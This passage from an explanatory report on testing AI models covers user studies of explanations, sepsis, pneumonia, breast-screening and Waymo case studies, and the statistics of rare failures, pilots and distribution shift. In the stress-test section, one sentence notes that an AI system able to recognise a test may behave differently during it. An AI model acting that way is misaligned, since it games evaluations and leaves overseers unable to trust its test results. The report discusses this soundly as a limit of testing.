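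A checkable explanation helps only if somebody checks it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they barely supported the answer. Designs that force people to think before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance, but they require more effort. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This may have affected DeltaTribe's analysts, who approved a feature list that matched their own views.

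The theory could become circular if researchers call an explanation "checkable" only after they see that it helped. A fair test would have one group rate how easy the explanations are to check and another group use them to make decisions. The theory is also limited to single answers, whereas an explanation can expose a fault in the whole model. If a feature list shows that a fracture model depends on the make of X-ray scanner, engineers can repair the model, even though the list would not help a doctor with any particular patient. This is still a kind of verification, but it requires somebody who can recognise the fault.

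### Data scientists who trusted their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average. Each participant inspected the model with either SHAP or a tool that displayed a type of model simple enough to plot one input at a time.

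The exercise contained six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the odd result at age 38, though the charts plainly showed it. One participant wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several took the explanations on trust, partly because the tools were popular and publicly available.

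The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. No more than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant, and around half did not understand them at all.

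People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also did better with the simpler model's charts than with SHAP. Training and a better choice of tool might therefore help. However, the survey participants could not explore the data themselves, and they might have been more careful with a model they were responsible for.

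In an older experiment, ordinary users were similarly indifferent to the quality of explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations that reflected a model's workings closely with ones that reflected them poorly. For a model that was 97% accurate, users reported an average trust of 2.7 with either kind of explanation. A vendor could therefore supply misleading explanations of an accurate model without its customers noticing.

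### Explanations for sleep specialists

Few experiments involve professionals doing their own work. Kraft and colleagues recruited eight people who score sleep recordings for a living. These scorers look for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began, either without explanation or with confidence scores and charts of the signals that had influenced it. Participants used it either from the start of a recording or to check a recording they had already scored by hand.

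The eight participants rated the explained version 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the unexplained version 7.4, and all of them said the explained version helped them validate the AI's suggestions. But using the explained version took about twice as long. The median time was 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without when participants scored by hand and then checked, and 36 and 18 minutes when they had the AI from the start. The instructions required them to engage with the explanations, and they became faster with practice, so the difference might shrink in routine use.

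Whether the AI improved participants' work depends on which labels are taken as correct. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Against the hospital's own labels, which the AI was also trained on, the average score rose from 0.42 without the AI to 0.56 with it, and the AI alone scored 0.70. Against a consensus of the eight participants and the hospital's scorer, the average was 0.57 with or without the AI. When using the AI, participants found more of the true arousals but also added more false ones.

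The AI may therefore have taught them the hospital's style of scoring without making them more accurate. The consensus also favoured the participants' own unaided work, because it included that work, and the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

The evidence that explanations helped is also mixed. When participants checked their finished work against the AI, their scores, based on the hospital's labels, came about 30% closer to the AI's own score with explanations than without. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI had scored lower on the one used with explanations, which made its score easier to approach. Participants averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. When they had the AI from the start, they averaged 0.54 with explanations and 0.58 without.

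One participant came to trust the unexplained AI so much that they checked only the moments it had flagged and finished in five minutes. This worked well on that recording, but the participant would have missed any arousal that the AI missed.

### From volunteers to organisations

Random assignment lets experiments isolate causes in a way that field studies cannot. At DeepNetwork, for example, the churn and loan projects differed in too many other ways to show how much the feature list mattered. The experiments give good evidence that an accuracy figure can change behaviour before anyone has used the model, and that people can come to rely on a model more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

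The size of these effects at work is less certain. According to Kraft and colleagues, only about 20% of evaluations of AI explanations involve users at all, and about 5% involve real users doing real tasks. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 healthcare papers and found 82 suitable. They excluded 84 because no users had evaluated the explanations and 18 because participants lacked relevant knowledge.

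Volunteers also have little to lose. The 10-cent bonus had no detectable effect on the speed-dating participants, but Yin and colleagues caution that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might behave differently. The participants learned the model's score within one session, whereas a bank may wait years to find out which borrowers default. Without such feedback, the stated accuracy could influence people for much longer than it did in the experiment.

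In most of these experiments, one person sees the evidence, decides and bears the consequences. A company may divide these roles among a manager who buys the model, an employee who uses it and a customer who is harmed by its mistakes. The employee may follow a model they distrust because their manager expects it, or ignore one they trust because they would be blamed for an error. The bets in the 2015 studies resemble the manager's decision to adopt a model, while the speed-dating task is closer to the employee's daily work. Results from one may therefore not apply to the other.

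An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by running a similar experiment on its own staff. It could show explanations to a random half of them and include past cases with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong. It should then count separately how often each group accepts the model's right answers and its wrong ones.

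## Systems whose tests held up and systems whose tests misled

Researchers who run an experiment know whether the accuracy figure they show people is true, but an organisation that builds or buys a model has to find out for itself. Enough evidence now exists on five well-known systems, four in medicine and one on the roads, to judge how reliable their early test results were.

### A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

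Researchers trained models on past records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals short of beds could admit those at highest risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described one of these models in 2015. According to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), the model was fitted to the records of 14,199 patients and associated asthma with a lower risk of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

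The records were accurate. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that asthma patients typically went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) points out that the model apparently had no input for intensive care, so the benefit of the treatment looked like a benefit of asthma.

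An invented example shows why ordinary tests miss this kind of error. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients matches the death rate among past patients, so it passes a held-out test. It would also pass external validation at another hospital that sends its asthma patients to intensive care. A silent trial would not reveal the error either, because doctors who cannot see the predictions would treat patients as before. The error does harm only when a hospital acts on the predictions and sends asthma patients home, which raises their death rate from 5% to 20%.

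The researchers found the problem by reading a simpler model. The 2019 survey describes a rule-based system that contained the rule that having asthma means lower risk. Caruana and colleagues also used a readable model called a GA²M, which adds up contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs, so a doctor can see on a graph how each one affects the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that such models can match random forests and neural networks when the data have a moderate number of meaningful inputs.

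The researchers then chose to use a logistic regression, a more transparent model that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. It would probably contain the same mistake if fitted to the same records, but a doctor could see the weight on asthma and correct it. The 2018 paper suggests another remedy, adding an input for the care patients received and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. This may not work well if nearly every asthma patient received intensive care, because the records would then contain hardly any who did not, and the model's predictions for such patients would be little better than guesses.

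An explanation helped here before the model could harm anyone, but it relied on doctors already knowing that asthma is dangerous. They might have mistaken a similar error involving an obscure blood test for a discovery.

### Epic's sepsis models

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is usually easy to interpret, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it proprietary.

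Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a trade magazine, reported both results as the percentage of sepsis cases the model could identify. The magazine had confused AUC with recall, which shows how little people may learn from a figure they have to act on.

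The two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes in order to be paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill, which matters because a warning is useful only if it comes in time.

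Another weakness was that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because they had already noticed the problem. If Epic had published the list of inputs, a hospital might have spotted this weakness without testing, but it would still have needed a test to find out how much the weakness mattered.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, cites outside tests of Epic's sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital could therefore have learned little from either Epic's figure or Michigan's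 about how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, which is harder to follow than logistic regression, and each hospital can tune it on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had already tuned it. For the middle two rows of the table, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

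| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% recall | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk score (0 to 100) that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version, running in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14%. The new version did better at every site. Epic staff told the researchers in a video meeting that its AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites, and this time the developer's claim held up.

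The table also shows why a good AUC is not enough to decide whether to use the model. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so the researchers excluded these patients. The exclusion resembles the data scientist's deletion of borderline leads at AutoServe, but Wong and colleagues report its size, and a hospital can tell which patients have no reliable score.

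False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would develop within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if any case later in the stay counts as a success. The 2021 study became known for a worse figure, 109 patients to evaluate for each case, but such figures mean little without the time window.

The test counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version came in, which suggests that the effect was small. They did not study whether fewer patients died. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

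### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own model, Sepsis Watch, to replace a warning system that had produced pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some patients. Staff had cancelled 86% of the pop-ups. Sepsis Watch uses a recurrent neural network, a type suited to data that arrive over time. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) write in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that the developers made no deliberate effort to explain the model's outputs because sepsis has many causes, the treatment is much the same for all of them, and doctors already rely on laboratory tests whose workings they do not fully understand.

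On held-out data from 2014 and 2015, the model had an AUC of 0.88. On emergency visits in 2018, its AUC was 0.94, but this was a different group of patients, so the model had not necessarily improved. The developers gave staff a one-page sheet, modelled on a drug label, that listed both figures, warned against using the model in intensive care and stated that the model was not interpretable.

A three-month silent trial followed. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check the alert threshold. They agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour, which one nurse could handle. At the chosen threshold, precision was 20%.

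That precision is no better than Epic's second version achieved in three of the four health systems, although the definitions and thresholds differ. It seems to have been tolerable because a specialist nurse saw the alerts first and phoned the doctor responsible, who decided whether the patient had sepsis. Nurses began reading the patient's record before they called so that they could answer the doctor's questions and give reasons, which the model did not. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even if model outputs do not.

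Test scores alone did not persuade the staff. Managers wanted statistics, but doctors and nurses wanted to see individual cases, so the team presented some the model had got right and some it had got wrong. Doctors and nurses who had helped with the design recommended the model to their colleagues. All this took about 8,000 hours of paid staff time, which few smaller hospitals could afford. Even so, staff may have trusted the model too much at first, and they adjusted with experience.

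Duke's model also used antibiotics as an input, and its developers found that including such signs of doctors' actions improved performance. Someone reading the two input lists would have had the same worry about Duke's model as about Epic's first version, and only testing could show whether either gave useful warnings.

It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch saves lives. Duke launched it on 5 November 2018 and planned to compare results from before and after the launch. The team considered randomising patients but feared that the same trained staff would treat both groups. A registry entry copied in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and an end date of July 2019, but the full results seem never to have appeared in a journal.

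The published claims about the system are promotional. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built it, says that Duke doubled its compliance with a set of treatments due within three hours. This must refer to the official measure that hospitals report to the government, because compliance on the team's own measure was already 51% before the launch and could not have doubled. HIMSS, a health technology association that certified Duke's use of electronic records, says that the programme cut sepsis deaths by 31%, but does not describe a comparison group.

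Better care is not the only reason a death rate can fall after a hospital introduces a new system. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 9 die. If the new system leads staff to diagnose 30 more patients with milder cases, and none of them die, the death rate falls from 9% to about 7% even though nobody was saved. HIMSS does not say whether Duke ruled this out.

The trial's main outcome was compliance with the treatment bundle. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 studies and found no good evidence that compliance is associated with fewer deaths. Sepsis Watch could therefore increase compliance without improving survival.

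Sepsis Watch's predictions carry over to other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran the model on 205,005 visits at Summa Health, a community hospital system, and found AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96 at four sites. However, several of the researchers had helped build the model. Mark Sendak, one of its developers, said in Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* that he hoped for trials guided by outside partners with no stake in the results.

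### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden's public breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this standard reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a neural network that scores each scan from 1 to 10. In the supported group, one radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help them make their decisions.

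*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the first safety analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

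Finding more cancers is not always better, because screening can detect tumours that would never have caused harm and so expose women to unnecessary treatment. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed.

The latest results, also in the position paper, show 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. It therefore supports the claim that AI support saved labour without causing many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

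Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers that screening found, so every extra cancer detected raises it, including any that would have stayed harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the position paper presents as reassuring. This suggests a real benefit, though a clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence, and a fall in deaths would be stronger still.

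These results did not require anyone to explain a single score. Randomisation would also have exposed an error like the one in the pneumonia model, because it measures the effect of using the system. How the hospitals used the software probably mattered too. Breast radiologists at Urbanside mostly dismissed their tool's marks. In MASAI, the score determined how many people read a scan, so the savings in reading work did not depend on anyone believing a mark. The extra detections still depended on radiologists, who had to decide which women to call back.

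The evidence applies to one version of the software. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A clinic that buys version 2.1 can therefore rely on a randomised trial of version 1.7 and a test of version 2.1 on past scans. Most buyers have less evidence than this, but an explanation of individual scores would not replace a trial of the new version.

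### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The cars' neural networks make far too many decisions for anyone to review, so the case for their safety depends largely on their track record. Waymo reports that its cars drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026.

The company's comparison with human drivers, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), covers five areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. EVwire, a trade news site, gives the number of crashes avoided. Together, these figures imply roughly the following totals.

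| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The results have been stable. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82%. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, so one more would lower it from 94% to 92%. The other figures are based on more crashes. Deaths are rarer still, so comparing them requires far more miles.

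Waymo did this analysis itself, but it could not easily make up the crash data, because US law requires it to report crashes to the federal road-safety agency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies need not disclose how far their cars drive, though Waymo does so voluntarily. The title states the institute's conclusion, but any outside analysis that uses Waymo's mileage still depends on the company for half of the crash-rate calculation.

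Only a very large error in Waymo's reported mileage would reverse the result. If Waymo had driven half the miles it reports, the expected number of serious crashes would be 24 instead of 48, and the three it had would still be 88% fewer. The reduction in injury crashes would still be 64%.

The choice of human benchmark is more open to doubt. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the result does not cover motorways. People also often fail to report minor bumps, so counts of serious injuries and deployed airbags are more trustworthy than counts of small collisions. Insurance claims provide a different kind of check, because claimants have no reason to protect Waymo and insurers have money at stake in deciding who was at fault.

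A car can also do harm without crashing. The Verge Today (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such events rarely appear in the crash reports, so they could become more common without changing any of Waymo's percentages.

Explanations would add little to the overall comparison, since a crash counts whatever caused it, but they would be useful after a particular failure. Engineers who want to stop cars from blocking ambulances need to know why one did, and they cannot learn that from the total number of miles.

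### Testers, data and outcomes

Epic's first model is a good argument for outside testing, because its users learned how poorly it could perform only when hospitals checked it themselves. But who runs a test does not determine whether it will mislead people. Epic's own figures for its second version were about right. An independent team that tested the pneumonia model on new records would have confirmed that it was accurate, and might have made people more willing to use it.

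The source of the test data matters more for some systems than for others. Epic's second version needed a cutoff score of 14 in one hospital and 37 in another to catch the same share of cases, so every buyer has to test it locally. Crashes involving driverless cars are measured the same way in Phoenix and Atlanta, though a good record in Phoenix is still only indirect evidence about Atlanta.

The cases differ most clearly in how closely the measured outcome matched the one that mattered. Hospitals needed to know which pneumonia patients would die without intensive care, but their records showed which patients died despite receiving it. They also needed early warnings of sepsis, but Epic tested its model against billing codes. Duke measured whether staff gave the recommended treatments, which may or may not save lives. The outcomes measured in MASAI were closer to what patients care about,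 and Waymo's crash counts are closer still to what matters, since avoiding injuries is a large part of what people want from a safe driver.

A randomised trial could in principle have exposed the pneumonia model's flaw without any explanation, by sending asthma patients home and counting the deaths. Reading the model first was safer and much cheaper, but reading a model could not have shown that Transpara finds more cancers or that Waymo's cars crash less. It makes sense to inspect a model, or a readable version of it, before running a trial when a wrong prediction could kill someone and specialists can recognise a dangerous pattern.

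These five cases cannot show how often tests mislead, because they are not a random sample. The pneumonia model is famous because of its flaw. The Michigan team had the staff to test Epic's model and a reason to publish a surprising result, whereas a hospital that switches off a disappointing tool usually publishes nothing. Reports of success are just as selective. Duke's developers wrote the main accounts of their own project, and a driverless-car company with a worse record than Waymo's can withhold its mileage data.

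## How much a test or a track record can prove

Even a company that publishes its complete record can prove only a limited amount with it. A thousand cases are enough to measure a common error fairly well. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, its true accuracy on cases of that kind is probably between 88% and 92%. Measuring rare failures takes far more cases, and some weaknesses in a test remain no matter how many cases it includes.

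### No failures so far

Suppose a model has handled 3,000 cases without a serious failure. To find out which failure rates this record rules out, take a possible rate, p, and work out how likely the clean run would then have been. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, all n cases go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

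(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Under the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A hospital that checks a model against 50 patient records and finds no mistakes can claim only that the error rate is below about 6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in keyhole operations. They credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 cases.

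The rule sets the limit on the failure rate too low if the cases are not independent. A bank that sees no defaults among 3,000 loans in a boom year has learned little about a recession, which could push many of those borrowers into default together. The rule also holds only if staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Another objection is that the rule ignores everything the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who use the 95% limit to be cautious may make worse decisions when they put it into further calculations. Suppose a hospital has had 3,000 cases without a failure and wants to know how many failures to plan for in the next 10,000. Based on the limit, it would plan for ten. If it instead began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it would expect about three, and another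 standard starting assumption for someone with no prior information gives fewer than two. The paper recommends using all the available information instead, such as the failure rates of similar systems.

That is good advice for a new version of a familiar operation. With a new opaque model, though, the prior information may be little more than confidence in the vendor, and a hospital that included it would be counting its implicit trust as evidence.

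### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company needs enough miles without a death to rule out that rate:

n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

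This is the easiest of the three questions Kalra and Paddock asked. The table shows the miles needed to answer each at 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

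Waymo's 220.6 million miles would therefore be too few to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than the 2013 average, even if they had caused no deaths at all. They are enough for a good comparison of injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. A smaller advantage takes many more miles to show. If driverless cars were only 5% less deadly than human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

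The human benchmark also changes, so an old comparison becomes less useful as human driving gets safer. In 1994 the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and at that rate about 173 million miles without a death would have been enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Waymo has since built much of its record by running a taxi service. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence if early results on common crashes are good, but passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while the company learns about rare ones.

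### Why a new version needs a new record

Software that controls an aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that testers can justify only fairly modest claims about software's reliability.

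Failures usually become rarer as developers repair faults, so developers could instead use this trend to predict when a program will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli did this for a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

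The trend is also weaker evidence than a record of the finished program, because each repair creates a version that nobody has yet used. Suppose a model fails once in 3,000 cases and its makers retrain it to correct the mistake. They can run the new version on the old cases, but if they used those cases to adjust it, the cases are no longer a held-out test. With ordinary software, a reviewer can sometimes establish that a repair affects only one function, but retraining a neural network usually changes numbers throughout the network, so correcting one kind of mistake may introduce another.

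The old version's record still has some value. If the old and new versions give the same answers on thousands of fresh cases, the new one probably makes common mistakes about as often as the old one did. But the comparison may not include any of the rare cases that matter most.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 3 billion hours. But independence is hard to prove. If two versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Models that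 learn from the same records are even less likely to fail independently.

Most organisations need far less reliability than this. A bank expects its credit model to misjudge some borrowers, and a few thousand repaid and unpaid loans will show roughly how often it does. Testing is inadequate when one failure in a million cases would be too many.

### How large a pilot has to be

Organisations usually run a pilot to find out whether using a model improves some result. Suppose 30% of the customers on a churn list will leave if nobody contacts them, as the better of DeltaTribe's two models would imply, and the company hopes that phoning them will cut this to 25%. It divides the list at random into two groups, or "arms", and phones only the customers in one. Chance alone will produce some difference between the proportions of customers who leave in the two arms.

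The company has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when the calls do nothing, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect if it is real. The number of customers needed in each arm is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The middle part measures how much the two churn rates vary by chance. The last part is the square of the expected improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large requires about four times as many customers.

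| Fall in churn | Customers needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% to 28% | 8,100 |
| 30% to 29% | 32,600 |

At 1,000 names a month, a company would need two and a half months of lists for the second row, and longer if many names appeared more than once. It would then have to wait to see who left.

A pilot with 100 customers in each arm would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%. The observed difference would have to be at least about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant, more than twice the real effect. Pilots this small therefore miss most real improvements of this size, and the few that detect one greatly overestimate it. A director who promises to call a model a failure if the pilot shows no effect should first check that the pilot is large enough to detect the expected improvement.

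### Pilots without a control group

Many companies would phone everyone on the list and compare churn with the previous quarter, which does not separate the model's effect from other causes of lower churn, such as a price cut or a competitor's bad month. Including more customers would not help, since such changes affect all of them. This comparison can therefore make a useless model look good, or hide the benefit of a useful one if the economy gets worse during the pilot.

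The way a model chooses customers can also make it look more effective than it is. Suppose it flags people whose use of the service has dropped sharply, and the company phones them. Some of them were on holiday and would have returned to normal without a call. Their recovery will look like a success for the model unless the company can see that just as many customers recovered in a group it did not phone.

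The control group determines what the company learns. If it phones half of the flagged customers and leaves the other half alone, it learns whether the calls reduce churn. To test the model, it has to compare the model's list with whatever staff would have used instead. DeltaTribe could have split its customers at random into two groups and made the same number of calls in each, with staff using the model's list in one group and the analysts' own judgement in the other. If churn had been equal in both groups, the model would have added nothing, even if the calls had helped.

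### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. When they do not, this is called distribution shift. In its simplest form, the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of a firm's established customers and 70% of its new ones. If nine in ten customers in the test are established, the model scores 92.5%. If the firm then grows until half of its customers are new, accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model has not changed.

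A firm that has scored the two groups separately can predict this fall. A change in what the inputs mean is harder to prepare for. Low use of a service may signal that a customer is about to leave, until the company introduces a cheap plan for occasional users. The old data would not show how those customers behave.

Two models with the same test score may also react differently to the same change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Training a neural network normally starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to a different model. The researchers trained 50 image-recognition models whose accuracy was nearly equal on held-out data but varied much more on distorted images.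 Models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs also performed alike on images from familiar types of camera but differently on images from a type missing from the training data.

In an invented example, every tumour in a hospital's records is both dark and irregular in shape, and no healthy tissue is dark or irregular. One model learns to identify tumours by their darkness and another by their irregular shape. Both get a perfect score on held-out images from the same hospital. A new scanner that makes all tissue look darker would make the first model fail but would not affect the second, and the hospital cannot tell from the scores which model it bought.

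Underspecification differs from the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. In the pneumonia case, the wrong pattern fitted the records best, so a better score on similar records would have misled the researchers further. With underspecification, a good pattern fits just as well as a bad one, and which of them the model learns depends partly on chance. A company that retrains a model by the same method and gets the same score therefore cannot assume that the new version will perform as well as the old one on unfamiliar cases.

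D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can expose such differences. Testers can score the model separately on each important group, try it on altered or unfamiliar data, or change one detail that should not matter and see whether the output changes. In the tumour example, darkening the images would show the difference between the two models. The company could then train several versions and keep the one that does best on these tests.

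A stress test can show that a model fails on darkened images only if somebody thinks of darkening them. Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes the researchers as calling it "a major challenge" to design stress tests that match the real use and cover the likely failures. Testers who use a stress test to choose among many versions of a model need a fresh one to judge the version they chose. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, and then even many good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

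### Predictions that change what happens

A prediction may also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose a churn model flags 1,000 customers, of whom 300 would leave without a call. Staff phone all 1,000 and persuade 100 of the 300 to stay. The records show that only 200 flagged customers left, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 30%, because each customer persuaded to stay counts as a false alarm. More successful calls would lower the apparent precision further.

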